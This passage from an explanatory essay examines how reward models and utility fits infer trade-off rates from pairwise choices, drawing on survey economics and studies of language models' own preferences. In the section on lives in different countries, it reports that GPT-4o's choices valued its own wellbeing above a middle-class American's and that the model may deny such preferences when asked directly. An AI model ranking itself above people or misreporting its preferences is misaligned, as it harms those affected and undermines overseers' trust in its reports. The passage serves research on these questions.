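The means for the smallest and largest programmes differ by $8, with a 95% margin of error of about $29. The implied value of a bird therefore depends almost entirely on how many birds the question mentions. Reward models could have the same problem. If annotators would read for 4 extra minutes to avoid an answer with errors, whether it has one error or ten, then avoiding each error is worth 4 minutes in the one-error comparisons and 24 seconds in the ten-error comparisons.

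In a second experiment by Desvousges and colleagues, about oil spills, 34% of respondents said yes when asked whether they would pay $1,000. When asked to name their own amount, only 3% named $1,000 or more.

Carson, who led the economic part of the government's damage assessment for the spill, argues that the bird study was a poor test. Respondents also read that the share of the bird population at stake was "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" or "about 2%". Someone who cares about the survival of the population could reasonably treat all three as small. When another economist, Michael Hanemann, repeated the survey with shares of 1% and 10%, people offered significantly more for the larger share. Carson also counts 30 comparisons between separate groups in which people paid more for a larger amount. In two large interview studies, one about chemical deposits off Los Angeles and one about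 an Australian conservation zone, the larger programme drew almost twice as much money as the smaller one.

These results show that survey answers can change with quantity, but a trade-off rate requires them to change by the right amount, which is harder to test. Diamond and Hausman (1994), in *Contingent Valuation*, proposed an adding-up test. The amount people would pay for two goods together should equal what they would pay for one, plus what they would pay for the other once they had the first. Diamond and Hausman knew of no survey that had passed, and concluded that respondents lacked preferences about the goods. Carson replies that students failed the same test with coffee and pizza, which they buy often. That defends surveys against the charge that they are unusually bad, but it also suggests that answers to such questions fail to add up even when the goods have prices.

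The dispute has continued. *Contingent Valuation* (Hausman, 2012) called the method hopeless and argued that respondents often invent their answers on the spot. *From Hopeless to Curious?* (Haab, Interis and colleagues, 2013) answered that the question was still open. *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation* (Lopes and Kipperberg, 2020) examined a survey about preventing four sizes of oil spill in Arctic Norway. Its main analysis found ambiguous evidence that people would pay more to prevent larger spills.

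The best evidence for the surveys comes from goods whose value can be partly inferred from behaviour, such as fishing sites that people drive to or clean air that raises house prices. Carson and colleagues collected 616 comparisons from 83 studies and found that survey values averaged 0.89 times the values inferred from behaviour, with a correlation of 0.78. Carson acknowledges clear publication bias in this literature. The comparisons also cannot cover goods whose value can't be inferred this way, including much of what people value in an honest or kind answer.

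### Paying for a gain and accepting a loss

People usually demand much more to give something up than they would pay to get it. Carson offers two explanations. The psychological one is that losses weigh more heavily than equal gains. The other is that income limits what people can pay but not what they can demand. If nothing they could buy would replace a ruined coastline, the two amounts can differ greatly even for a perfectly consistent person. Carson cites a review that found similar gaps in surveys and in experiments with real transactions.

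Suppose a reader would accept 3 extra minutes of reading to remove an error from a draft, but would want the draft to be 9 minutes shorter before accepting a new error. If this gap persists for small changes, the trade-off rate has no single value at the current draft. The reader's utility has a kink there, with a rate of 3 minutes per error in one direction and 9 in the other. A smooth score has one slope at each point, so it cannot represent both rates.

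Annotators who compare two finished answers own neither of them, so the kink may not affect their choices much. It is more likely to matter when people judge edits to an existing answer. The trade-off rates learned from the two kinds of data could then differ even though nobody's values had changed.

### People who refuse to trade

Some people would not accept any amount of convenience for a breach of privacy, or any amount of money for a life. Psychologists call such commitments protected values and the exchanges that violate them taboo trade-offs. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, describe a principled version of this refusal. On some Kantian views, people could put a price on a rational agent, but doing so would violate that agent's dignity.

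The simplest model of a refusal to trade one good for another is a lexicographic preference. Suppose an answer's privacy and convenience can each take any value from 0 to 1. The chooser picks the answer with more privacy and considers convenience only if privacy is equal. No gain in convenience makes up for any loss of privacy, so there is no finite trade-off rate.

The economist Gerard Debreu showed in 1954 that no real-valued utility can represent such a preference. Suppose some utility u could. For every level of privacy p, the chooser prefers (p, 1) to (p, 0), so u(p, 1) is greater than u(p, 0), and some rational number q(p) lies between them. If p′ is greater than p, the chooser prefers even (p′, 0) to (p, 1), so q(p′) is greater than q(p). Every level of privacy would therefore have its own rational number. This is impossible, because the rational numbers can be arranged in a numbered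 list and the real numbers between 0 and 1 cannot.

The argument needs attributes that vary continuously. Written answers are finite strings of characters, so they can be listed, and any complete and transitive ranking of items that can be listed can be represented by numerical scores. A developer can therefore score answers in an order that always puts privacy first. Debreu's result does rule out doing this with a continuous function of continuously graded attributes. If a continuous score rises with convenience, some gain in convenience will offset a small enough loss of privacy.

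Fitting a logit model produces a trade-off rate even when some annotators would never accept the trade. Suppose 30% of annotators always reject an answer that leaks private information. The other 70% consider a leak as bad as 5 extra minutes of reading, with a weight of 0.6 per minute. Developers collect comparisons in which the leaking answer saves either 3 or 9 minutes.

| Time saved by the leaking answer | Actual share rejecting the leak | Share predicted by the fitted model |
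|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 83.8% | 83.8% |
| 9 minutes | 35.8% | 35.8% |
| 30 minutes | 30.0% | 0.02% |

The Bradley–Terry fit matches both observed shares exactly and gives a trade-off rate of 7.4 minutes per leak, even though almost a third of the annotators have no such rate. The error shows up only at larger time savings, where the model predicts that practically everyone will accept the leak.

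If all annotators refused every time, the loss would keep falling as the weight on leaks grew, so no finite weight would minimize it. The reported trade-off rate would then depend on when the developer stopped training. With a weight of 0.3 per minute, stopping at a leak weight of 6 would give a rate of 20 minutes per leak, and stopping at 9 would give 30. For answers of equal length, the two models would predict rejection of a leak with probabilities of 99.8% and 99.99%, a difference that would be hard to detect with a test set.

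A refusal in a survey may also have limits that the survey doesn't test. Someone who says that an assistant must never reveal a user's address might still want it to give the address to an ambulance crew. A developer can find out only by asking about such high-stakes cases, which ordinary comparison datasets rarely include.

### Options that are neither better nor equal

A person can be willing to trade and still be unable to rank two options. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, uses an example from Jean-Paul Sartre, whose student had to choose between joining the Free French forces and staying with his mother. The student found neither option better. Wang calls such options incommensurable if they are not equal either.

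The usual test is to improve one option slightly. Suppose the student would be slightly more useful to the Free French than he had thought. If the original options had been equal, this improvement would make joining the better option. But the student is still torn, so the options were not equal. The argument assumes only transitivity, which here means that if A+ is better than A, and A is equal to B, then A+ is better than B.

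*The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that values such as liberty, mercy and honesty have no common measure. On this view, there are no correct weights for a reward model to learn. Wang makes the more limited claim that incommensurability is a relation between options, not between kinds of value. A very helpful but slightly rude answer can be clearly better than a useless but perfectly polite one, even if helpfulness and courtesy have no exact exchange rate.

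One reply to the small-improvement argument is that hard choices are imprecise comparisons. Suppose a reader thinks removing an error is worth somewhere between 3 and 6 minutes. The reader cannot say whether to remove an error if doing so takes 5 minutes, and still cannot say if it takes 4.5, but would remove it if it took 2. The reader therefore passes the test for incommensurability but still has a trade-off rate, which is a range rather than a single number. Some philosophers go further and hold that an exact rate exists but the reader does not know it. Wang says that most philosophers in the field reject this, and that the student's choice would remain hard even if he could foresee every consequence.

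Reward modelling does not have to settle that dispute, because forced choices hide the difference. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, model a person with two utilities, such as one for accuracy and one for kindness. When an annotation task makes this person choose, they weight the two utilities by w and 1 − w, where w varies from one choice to the next around an average t. If D₁ and D₂ are answer A's advantages on the two utilities, then

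P(A over B) ≈ Φ( [t D₁ + (1 − t) D₂] / (τ |D₁ − D₂|) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and τ measures how much the weight varies.

Suppose the average weight is 0.5 and τ is 0.1. If A is ahead by 3 on accuracy and behind by 1 on kindness, its average advantage is 1, and the person chooses it 99% of the time. If A is ahead by 10 and behind by 8, its average advantage is again 1, but the person chooses it only 71% of the time. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that a fully rational person will look noisy. The noise is largest where the two values conflict most, which violates the Bradley–Terry assumption that noise is the same for every pair.

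Even splits still occur where t D₁ + (1 − t) D₂ = 0, so enough data would reveal a rate of t/(1 − t) between the two utilities. This rate would be a real fact about the person's choices, the average weight they use when a task forces them to decide. But the choices can't show whether the person would endorse that weight.

### Health states and years of life

Health economics provides the best reason to think that unpriced goods can have usable trade-off rates. Most patients cannot buy a year without pain, but health services have to decide whether a drug that relieves pain is worth more than one that prolongs life. Researchers therefore ask people to choose between imaginary lives, such as 10 years with moderate pain and 8 years in full health. They often analyse the answers with the same logit model that developers use for reward models.

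A simple version sets the utility of a life to

t × (a − d),

where t is its length in years, a is the value of a year in full health and d is the loss per year from the health problem. The value of a year with the problem, measured in years of full health, is (a − d)/a. If a = 0.5 and d = 0.1, the value is 0.8, so 10 years with the problem are worth 8 years without it. Analysts can put pain, immobility and anxiety on one scale in this way, and agencies use such scales to compare treatments.

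Years of life can serve as a unit of value, much as money does in travel models. They are divisible, people understand them, and more is nearly always better, except in states that people consider worse than death. No market exists to check the results against, so researchers mostly compare one kind of survey with another. In a time trade-off, people say how many years they would give up to be healthy. In a standard gamble, they say what risk of immediate death they would accept for a cure. The two methods produce broadly similar rankings of health states, but gambles usually give higher values, partly because people are reluctant to risk death. Some respondents refuse to give up any time in a time trade-off.

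Dangerous jobs tend to pay more, so people's behaviour offers a partial check on the value of avoiding death. According to Carson, survey estimates of how much money people would trade for a lower risk of death are smaller than estimates from wages, but of the same order of magnitude. This agreement is close enough to rule out absurd values, but not to choose between rates that differ by a factor of two or three.

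A reward model would need a common measure with similar properties. Reading time is divisible, but participants in the PRISM dataset gave higher ratings to longer responses, so it is unclear whether people want more or less of it. Waiting time may be better, since almost nobody wants to wait longer for the same answer. A developer could also check the estimates by offering users a slower but more careful mode and counting how many choose it.

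### Asking annotators what they would pay

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, propose using money after all. They start from the problem that comparing answers to the same prompt doesn't determine trade-offs between different prompts. Suppose that, across three prompts, one language model corrects a dangerous medical error, worth 100, and another slightly improves the style of the other two answers, worth 0.2 each. The second model wins two of the three comparisons, although the first is far better.

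No training method can always find the best model from a record of wins and losses. The proof uses two models that differ on two prompts, with each model better on one of them. Two developers could agree about which answer is better on each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more. They would provide identical comparisons, so any method must select the same model for both, and one of them will get the wrong model.

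The proof covers only comparisons between answers to the same prompt, although the paper presents the result as a limit on all ordinal data, meaning data that record only which option is better. A developer could also ask annotators whether they would rather have the medical correction or the two improvements in style. That question is still ordinal, and the answers would distinguish these two developers. Under the theory that Whitfill and Slocum use, enough such comparisons between whole models, including mixtures of models, would let a developer determine the scores up to their unit and a constant for each prompt.

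Their own solution is to ask annotators for the most they would pay to get the better answer instead of the worse one. If w is the stated amount, they fit the scores by minimising

Σ ( s(better) − s(worse) − w )².

The score is then in dollars, and its slope with respect to an attribute is that attribute's price. They prove that, with enough data, maximising the average score selects the best model for any developer whose preferences satisfy four axioms and whose utility is linear in money. Two of the axioms, continuity and completeness, assume away lexicographic refusal and incommensurability, respectively.

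Whitfill and Slocum hired five labellers, who put a monetary value on the improvement from the worse answer to the better one in more than 25,000 pairs. Naming an amount took about 6% to 10% longer than only choosing the better answer. The amounts were hypothetical. On a small shared set of pairs, the labellers agreed with each other about 67% of the time.

The most direct test used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so that a labeller could judge each model as a whole. Training on stated amounts favoured a model the labeller liked at least as much as the other in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for training on ordinary comparisons. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, training on amounts favoured such a model 44 times and training on comparisons did so 16 times, with both choices counted when the labeller liked the models equally.

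This is good evidence that stated amounts contain information about importance that wins and losses leave out. It is weaker evidence about prices, because the test compares hypothetical amounts with another hypothetical judgment. Whitfill and Slocum also report that they piloted several versions of this experiment and expanded the one with promising results, which probably makes the advantage look larger than it is.

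They then trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on the full dataset, with and without the amounts. On new pairs, the two versions favoured the better answer about equally often, 51.6% of the time with amounts and 51.1% without. Weighting each pair by its stated value raised these figures to 56.7% and 52.8%. Training on amounts did worse on pairs that differed mainly in style (55.6% against 66.7%), as one would expect if it gives more weight to mistakes on pairs with high stated values.

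Differences in wealth also distort dollar valuations. A wealthy labeller may offer $10 for a correction that a poorer one values at $1, even though both care about it equally. Whitfill and Slocum suggest dividing each labeller's amounts by their standard deviation. If one labeller offers $10 and $2 for two improvements and another offers $1 and 20 cents, their adjusted amounts are identical, and both still value the first improvement five times as much as the second. The adjustment removes the effect of income, but it also removes any real difference in how much the two people care, and the result is no longer in dollars.

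People tend to overstate what they would pay when the payment is hypothetical. Carson cites a review of experiments in which the median study found that people offered 1.35 times as much when they did not have to pay. If people exaggerated by the same factor for every improvement, the exaggeration would cancel from the ratio of two prices. It would not cancel if they exaggerated more about safety than about style, perhaps because a high figure for safety makes them look responsible. Whitfill and Slocum did not test for this, or for the problem in the bird study. A simple check for the second problem would be to ask one group what they would pay to remove one error, and a separate group what they would pay to remove ten errors of the same kind.

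In some cases, labellers were asked to use a reference improvement, set to 1, as the unit instead of money. This avoids putting a price on safety and makes labellers' income irrelevant. But the reference has to mean the same thing to every labeller, and no market keeps its value stable.

### Hard limits and ranges instead of a rate

When people refuse to trade one good for another, a developer can respect the refusal by imposing a limit. Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, object that a weighted sum lets a high score on one value hide a serious violation of another. For example, if a privacy leak subtracts 5 points and each degree of helpfulness adds 1, six degrees of helpfulness outweigh a leak. They recommend strict priorities or fixed thresholds for requirements such as privacy and legality.

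Thresholds can also select answers that no weighted sum would. Suppose three answers score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on safety and helpfulness. With weights that add up to 1, the balanced answer always gets 4, and at least one of the others gets 5 or more. Requiring at least 3 on each value leaves only the balanced answer. A nonlinear score, such as the product of the two values, could also choose it, so this is an argument against constant trade-off rates, not against all trade-off rates.

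Limits work best when the rule is clear and compliance is easy to check. Benavoli and colleagues apply strict priority to shutdown commands. If a person tells the system to shut down, every action that evades the command ranks below every action that obeys it, however useful the unfinished task. Strict priority is harder to apply to risks. An answer with a one-in-a-million chance of leaking private information would rank below a useless answer with no chance of a leak, so a system that gave strict priority to avoiding leaks would refuse almost everything. The developer therefore has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

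That decision implies a trade-off rate. Suppose a developer allows one leak per 1,000 answers, and allowing two would raise the average score by 0.01. A developer who keeps the limit gives up 0.01 points per answer to avoid 0.001 leaks per answer, and so treats a leak as at least as bad as losing 10 points. At 0.3 points per minute of reading, that equals at least 33 minutes. The developer may never have considered that figure, and it will change whenever the model improves.

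For hard choices, the alternative is to allow incomplete preferences. Annotators could say they cannot compare two answers, and the reward model could give each answer several scores instead of one, preferring an answer only if all the scores agree. Benavoli and colleagues show in a simple game that a system that allows for incomparable options never does clearly worse by leaving the decision to a rational person than by acting on its own.

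The approaches lead to different judgments of the same edit. In the table, we assume that removing one error makes an answer longer, and that annotators' judgments support a single rate of 4 minutes per error, a rule against any errors, or a range of 3 to 6 minutes per error.

| Extra reading time | Single rate | No errors allowed | Range of rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | accept | accept | accept |
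| 5 minutes | reject | accept | undecided |
| 10 minutes | reject | accept | reject |

If people's judgments are imprecise, a range of trade-off rates summarizes them most accurately, but a language model has to write something even when the range doesn't settle which response is better. Spizzirri argues that keeping several objectives only postpones this problem. When the system acts, it must still apply some hidden weighting, choose arbitrarily or ask a person, and asking every time is impractical. This is a strong objection to using ranges everywhere, but a weaker one if unsettled cases are few and the system can ask the user a short question, such as whether they want the brief version or the careful one.

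Sometimes looking for another option is better than ranking the ones at hand. London and Mohseni describe an arborist and a baker who compete for the same rare orange until they realise that the arborist needs the seeds and the baker needs the rind. They prove that, under broad conditions, an agent should expect to gain by examining its options more closely before acting. If an option that seems worth 5 turns out to have two versions worth 4 and 6, the agent can take the better one. Similarly, a writer who seems to face a choice between a short answer and an accurate one may be able to achieve both by putting the correction in the first sentence and cutting three unnecessary paragraphs.

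## Exchange rates computed from language models' own choices

Researchers can ask a language model thousands of pairwise questions about lives, animals or public policies, then change the wording and ask again. Surveys of people about goods without prices rarely collect enough answers to check a trade-off rate this thoroughly. Language models are therefore a useful test of the method, because scarce data cannot explain its failures. The resulting rates describe the model's answers and are not evidence of what people value.

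### From forced choices to exchange rates

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models pairs drawn from 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. Each model had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers usually repeated each prompt ten times and showed every pair in both orders.

They then fitted Thurstone's random utility model, the version with normal noise, and gave each outcome its own average utility and its own variance.

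To compute exchange rates, they used outcomes of the form "N units of good X" and fitted a curve to the average utilities of each good:

U(N) = a ln N + b.

Two quantities are equivalent when their utilities are equal. Solving a₁ ln N₁ + b₁ = a₂ ln N₂ + b₂ gives

N₁ = exp( (a₂ ln N₂ + b₂ − b₁) / a₁ ).

Suppose both slopes are 1 and the intercepts are 0 and 0.7. One unit of the second good is then worth e^0.7, or about 2, units of the first, and the ratio is the same at every quantity. If the second slope is 0.8 instead, the ratio depends on the quantity:

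| Units of the second good | Equivalent units of the first, equal slopes | Equivalent units of the first, slopes 1 and 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 20 | 12.7 |
| 100 | 201 | 80 |
| 1,000 | 2,014 | 506 |

When the slopes are unequal, units of the second good are worth more than the same number of units of the first up to about 33 units, and less beyond that, so no single exchange rate applies at both ends of the table.

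When the slopes are equal, choices depend only on the ratio of the two quantities. A chooser who valued every life equally would produce this pattern if comparing 10 lives with 20 were as hard as comparing 100 with 200, so the logarithm alone does not show that the model neglects large numbers.

The exponential makes the rates sensitive to small errors in the fitted utilities, which ran from about −3 to 3 in the study. If a good's slope is 0.3, going from 1 unit to 1,000 raises its utility by about 2, a third of that range. Shifting one of two such curves by 0.2 multiplies or divides the exchange rate between the two goods by e^(0.2/0.3), or nearly 2. Mazeika and colleagues dropped a good when the mean squared error of its curve exceeded 0.05, which allows a typical error of 0.22 at each point.

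### Lives in different countries

The best-known result concerns OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o. Its choices implied that about 10 lives in the United States were worth one life in Japan. Lives in the United States also ranked below lives in China, which ranked below lives in Pakistan. In a comparison of religions, the implied rate was about 10 Christian lives to one atheist life. The model's choices also put its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may generate a denial when someone asks directly about such preferences.

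These findings concern one model of that time, but the evidence that the answers were ordered came from many models. Among the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle. The fitted utilities also correlated strongly across seven languages, several phrasings and different option labels.

Exchange rates can change substantially between phrasings of a question even when the utilities are strongly correlated. Suppose utilities vary across goods with a standard deviation of 1, and each of two phrasings shifts every good's utility curve by an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.2. The two sets of utilities then have a correlation of 0.96. But if each curve has a slope of 0.3 against the natural log of quantity, a one-standard-deviation difference between phrasings changes the exchange rate between two goods by a factor of 3.8.

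Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, found this kind of instability when they changed the task around the question. They had five models choose while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and compared those choices with the ones made when the question was asked alone. Across 50 outcomes, the categories stayed in broadly the same order, but exchange rates shifted by a median factor of 2.47. A shift of that size would turn 10 American lives per Japanese life into about 25 or about 4. The earlier robustness checks had surrounded the question with unrelated text, such as software logs, which has no bearing on the answer.

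In a separate experiment, Trhlik and colleagues had the models compare 15 countries on six traits. The choices changed significantly when the task changed in 37% of 300 tests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to the task of the five models, and Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest, was the least. More capable models may therefore need more checking across contexts, though five models are too few to establish a trend.

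### Allowing a neutral answer

Other critics object to the forced choice. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, repeated part of the experiment with an option to express indifference, and the main findings about country preferences did not replicate. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends" when asked which of two values they preferred. The share of such answers ranged from 48.2% to 100%.

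Mazeika and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. When a model has no clear preference, it often picks the same letter, "A" or "B", in whichever order the options appear. Averaging over both orders counts these answers as an even split, and they found that this made the fitted utilities much better at predicting new choices. They conclude that models express indifference by picking the same letter each time.

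Averaging over the two orders does not remove a slight lean towards the same outcome in both. If a model picks one Japanese life over one American life 60% of the time, but would call them equal if given that option, the fitted exchange rate is 2.3 to 1, assuming slopes of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 1 for the noise in the difference. A 75% share would give 9.5 to 1. A moderate preference can therefore produce a large exchange rate when the curve is flat.

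The neutral answer is not necessarily more accurate than a forced choice, since developers may have trained the model to give it. A forced choice may better predict what a model does when it has to allocate something, while the neutral option better describes what it does when it can decline. An exchange rate computed in one setting needs testing before it is applied to the other.

The same difficulty arises with goods that have prices. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) describes a person's wishes to a language model and asks it to judge flights, apartments and hotel rooms for that person. If the answers were consistent, a single utility function in dollars, minus the listed price, would reproduce the average response to every kind of question. No such function does, so if the person has a utility of this form, the answers to at least some of the questions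 must misestimate it. Even consistent answers could have been wrong about the person's utility.

### Testing for a single ordering

Chawla and colleagues tested whether one fixed utility per option, plus independent noise from a common distribution, could explain language models' choices. Seven open-weight models compared pairs of items from four sets of 50. They judged which joke was funnier, which person a self-driving car should sacrifice, which city was larger and which isotope had the longer half-life. The car question came from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that had collected human answers to such dilemmas.

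The test checks for strong stochastic transitivity, which every model with this kind of noise must satisfy. It measured the average violation across triples of items and estimated how large that violation would be by chance. To do this, it ranked items by their average win rate and fitted an increasing curve from the gap in win rates to the choice probability, without assuming a logistic or normal shape. Simulating 1,000 datasets from the curve gave the range of average violations that sampling error could produce.

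They rejected the single utility for nearly every combination of model and dataset. Wording and order do not explain the result, because the excess violations remained significant when they repeated the test separately for each of eight combinations of prompt and order. In the Moral Machine data, the median excess ranged from 2.6 to 9.2 percentage points across the models. In one case, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

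Chawla and colleagues treat the fit in *Utility Engineering* as an example of the assumption they reject, but this rejection does not directly refute the fit. The fit's noise can differ between outcomes, so it need not satisfy strong transitivity. Suppose A, B and C have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, with standard deviations of 3, 0.5 and 0.5. B beats C 92% of the time and A beats B 63% of the time, but A beats C only 74% of the time, whereas strong transitivity would require at least 92%. Choices between outcomes with equal average utilities still split evenly, so the exchange rates keep their meaning. But the fit does rule out cycles of majority preferences, so a genuine cycle like the one with the athlete would contradict it too.

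### Several orderings in one model

Chawla and colleagues propose that a language model's answers combine several consistent orderings. In their mixture, each answer comes from one of up to five components, chosen at random with fixed weights. Each component has its own Bradley–Terry scores and rate of coin-flip answers. They summarise the weights as an effective number of components, which is 1 when a single component has all the weight and k when k components share it equally.

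For the human Moral Machine answers, the effective number was 2.57. Choices in the largest component, with 59% of the weight, tended to protect children and pregnant women. Those in the second, with 26%, tended to protect doctors, executives and people who obeyed the law. The remaining 15% of the weight followed neither pattern. A mixture is expected because the answers came from many people. Among the language models, the effective number on the same dilemmas ranged from 1.00 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. Gemma 4's single ordering resembled the largest human component, with a rank correlation of 0.68.

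They checked whether the extra components were just fitting noise by withholding all comparisons of a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicting them from the rest. The mixture predicted the withheld comparisons at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry model in most cases, and its advantage was largest for the Moral Machine and the half-lives.

However, the mixture does not explain all of the violations. In 8 of the 28 combinations of model and dataset, including Gemma 4's moral choices, the effective number of components was 1.00, but the choices still violated strong transitivity more than a single utility allows. Something else must cause these violations, perhaps that some pairs are harder to compare than others. Chawla and colleagues also acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish several orderings from noise correlated across comparisons.

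Some components reflect factual errors rather than values. DeepSeek-R1 14B's main component ranked Denver 41st by population among the 50 cities, while two other components with a combined weight of 41% ranked it third, and both rankings are wrong. The same could happen with moral questions if a model sometimes misreads a description or misjudges a consequence.

As with annotators who disagree, a single utility fitted to a mixture of preferences can give an exchange rate that none of the components has. Suppose a model answers half the time as if one Japanese life equalled one American life, and half the time as if it equalled 100 American lives. If the quantities in the questions were spread symmetrically on a logarithmic scale, the fitted rate would be 10 American lives to one Japanese life.

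### Utilities and effort

A fitted utility might still matter if it predicted what a model does outside the questionnaire. Encouragingly, Mazeika and colleagues found that the largest models, when asked open-ended questions such as which painting to save from a fire, named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. The test still measures only choices, though, and a preference could also affect how well a model works.

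Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities to seven models' choices among religions, animal species, countries and policies. The choices about religions, species and countries concerned numbers of lives saved. The utilities predicted held-out choices with an average accuracy of 94.4%, and no fit fell below 88.9%.

Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts and technical incident reports, and translated Chinese texts. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor promised to fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. In one version the outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. Three language models judged the resulting 8,400 pairs of texts without seeing the sponsor's promise.

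| Comparison | Share of wins for the first version | 95% interval | Model–task combinations with a significant gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-utility against low-utility outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% | 0 of 28 |
| Explicit call for effort against none | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% | 25 of 28 |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% | 10 of 28 |

The second and third rows show that the models could write better and that the judges could tell the difference. Promised outcomes also had some effect. When the promised outcome was that the sponsor would fund something harmful, the text won only 40.5% of the time against one written with no promised outcome.

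Zhou and Ackerman also found no improvement from promising a high-utility outcome over promising none. This is evidence against the objection that a writer might try hard for both high- and low-ranked outcomes because even the low-ranked ones were usually good causes. The interval in the first row rules out a large average effect on quality, but not effects on other behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman cite a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences did predict their donation advice and refusals, with mixed or no effects on task performance.

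The trade-off rates in a reward model can do harm despite the lack of a link between utility and effort, because developers train language models on the reward model's scores. No such training connects a language model's answers about lives in Japan to the quality of its grant abstracts.

### Estimating preferences and errors together

Choices can also mislead because the chooser plans badly or answers carelessly. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, estimated preferences and such errors at the same time. Three language models played games with a scripted partner, in which they contributed to a common fund, paid to avert a shared loss or drew on a limited resource. The utility of a result was

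U = ( m [(1 − s) X + s Y] − q |X − Y| + e E ) / 10,

where X and Y are the tokens that the model and its partner receive, and E is a stated environmental benefit. The share s measures altruism, m is the weight on money, q is the weight on inequality and e is the weight on the environment. Other parameters describe how consistently the model picks the better action, how much it discounts later rounds, how often it looks only one round ahead, whether it tends to repeat itself and how often it picks at random.

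Even with unlimited choices from these games, the only preference parameters we could identify are s and two exchange rates, q/m and e/m, because here too choices do not separate the scale of utility from the amount of noise. Abels and colleagues therefore fix the units by requiring the absolute values of the three weights to sum to 1, which adds no information about preferences.

The rate e/m is the number of tokens that one unit of environmental benefit is worth. It has no upper limit, because m can be arbitrarily close to zero. The prior is uniform over all permitted combinations of the three weights, so the probability that e/m exceeds r is 1/(1 + r). Half the values are therefore below 1, but one in a hundred is above 99. The mean is infinite, the same problem that normally distributed weights cause in a mixed logit. The estimated rates are also unbounded and skewed, so they are reported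 as medians.

Bounded weights can hide how much a rate varies. When the models were told to care only about the environment, the estimate of e averaged 0.985 in the game about averting a loss and 0.423 in the game about a limited resource. If the rest of the weight were on money, these would correspond to about 66 and 0.7 tokens per unit of environmental benefit, a ninetyfold difference.

The models also played games without any instructions about what to value, and answered 15 sets of questions of the kind economists use to measure generosity and environmental concern. In the questions, all three models' choices gave a partner's tokens about as much weight as their own. In the games, estimated altruism was close to zero, and the weight on the environment was also lower than in the questions. The gap persisted in the final round, when there were no later decisions to plan for, so poor planning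 does not explain all of it.

The joint model, which allows for decision errors, predicted new choices better than one that assumed nearly perfect decisions, and parameters from one game usually helped to predict another. But a small contribution to the common fund can reflect indifference to the partner, neglect of later rounds or both. Abels and colleagues say that fitting preferences and decision errors together does not uniquely separate them.

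### Accurate predictions and uncertain rates

A good pairwise fit is evidence that a model's choices follow a rough order, at least in the setting researchers tested, but it sometimes provides almost no evidence about the exchange rates. Suppose researchers ask about 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 units of each of two goods whose curves have equal slopes. The ratio of the two quantities is always a power of ten, so exchange rates of 2 and 9 predict the same preferred option in all 16 pairs and have the same accuracy. Only the sizes of the majorities could distinguish the two rates, and the predicted sizes also depend on the assumptions about noise.

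Questions near the point where the fit predicts an even split would test an exchange rate more directly. If a fit values 10 American lives the same as one Japanese life, the model should usually prefer one Japanese life to 5 American lives, and 20 American lives to one Japanese life. It should do so in the tasks people will use it for, as well as when asked the bare question. A rate that more than doubled or halved between contexts would fail one of the two comparisons. Trhlik and colleagues measured a median shift of a factor of 2.47, so more than half of their exchange rates would fail even this lenient test.
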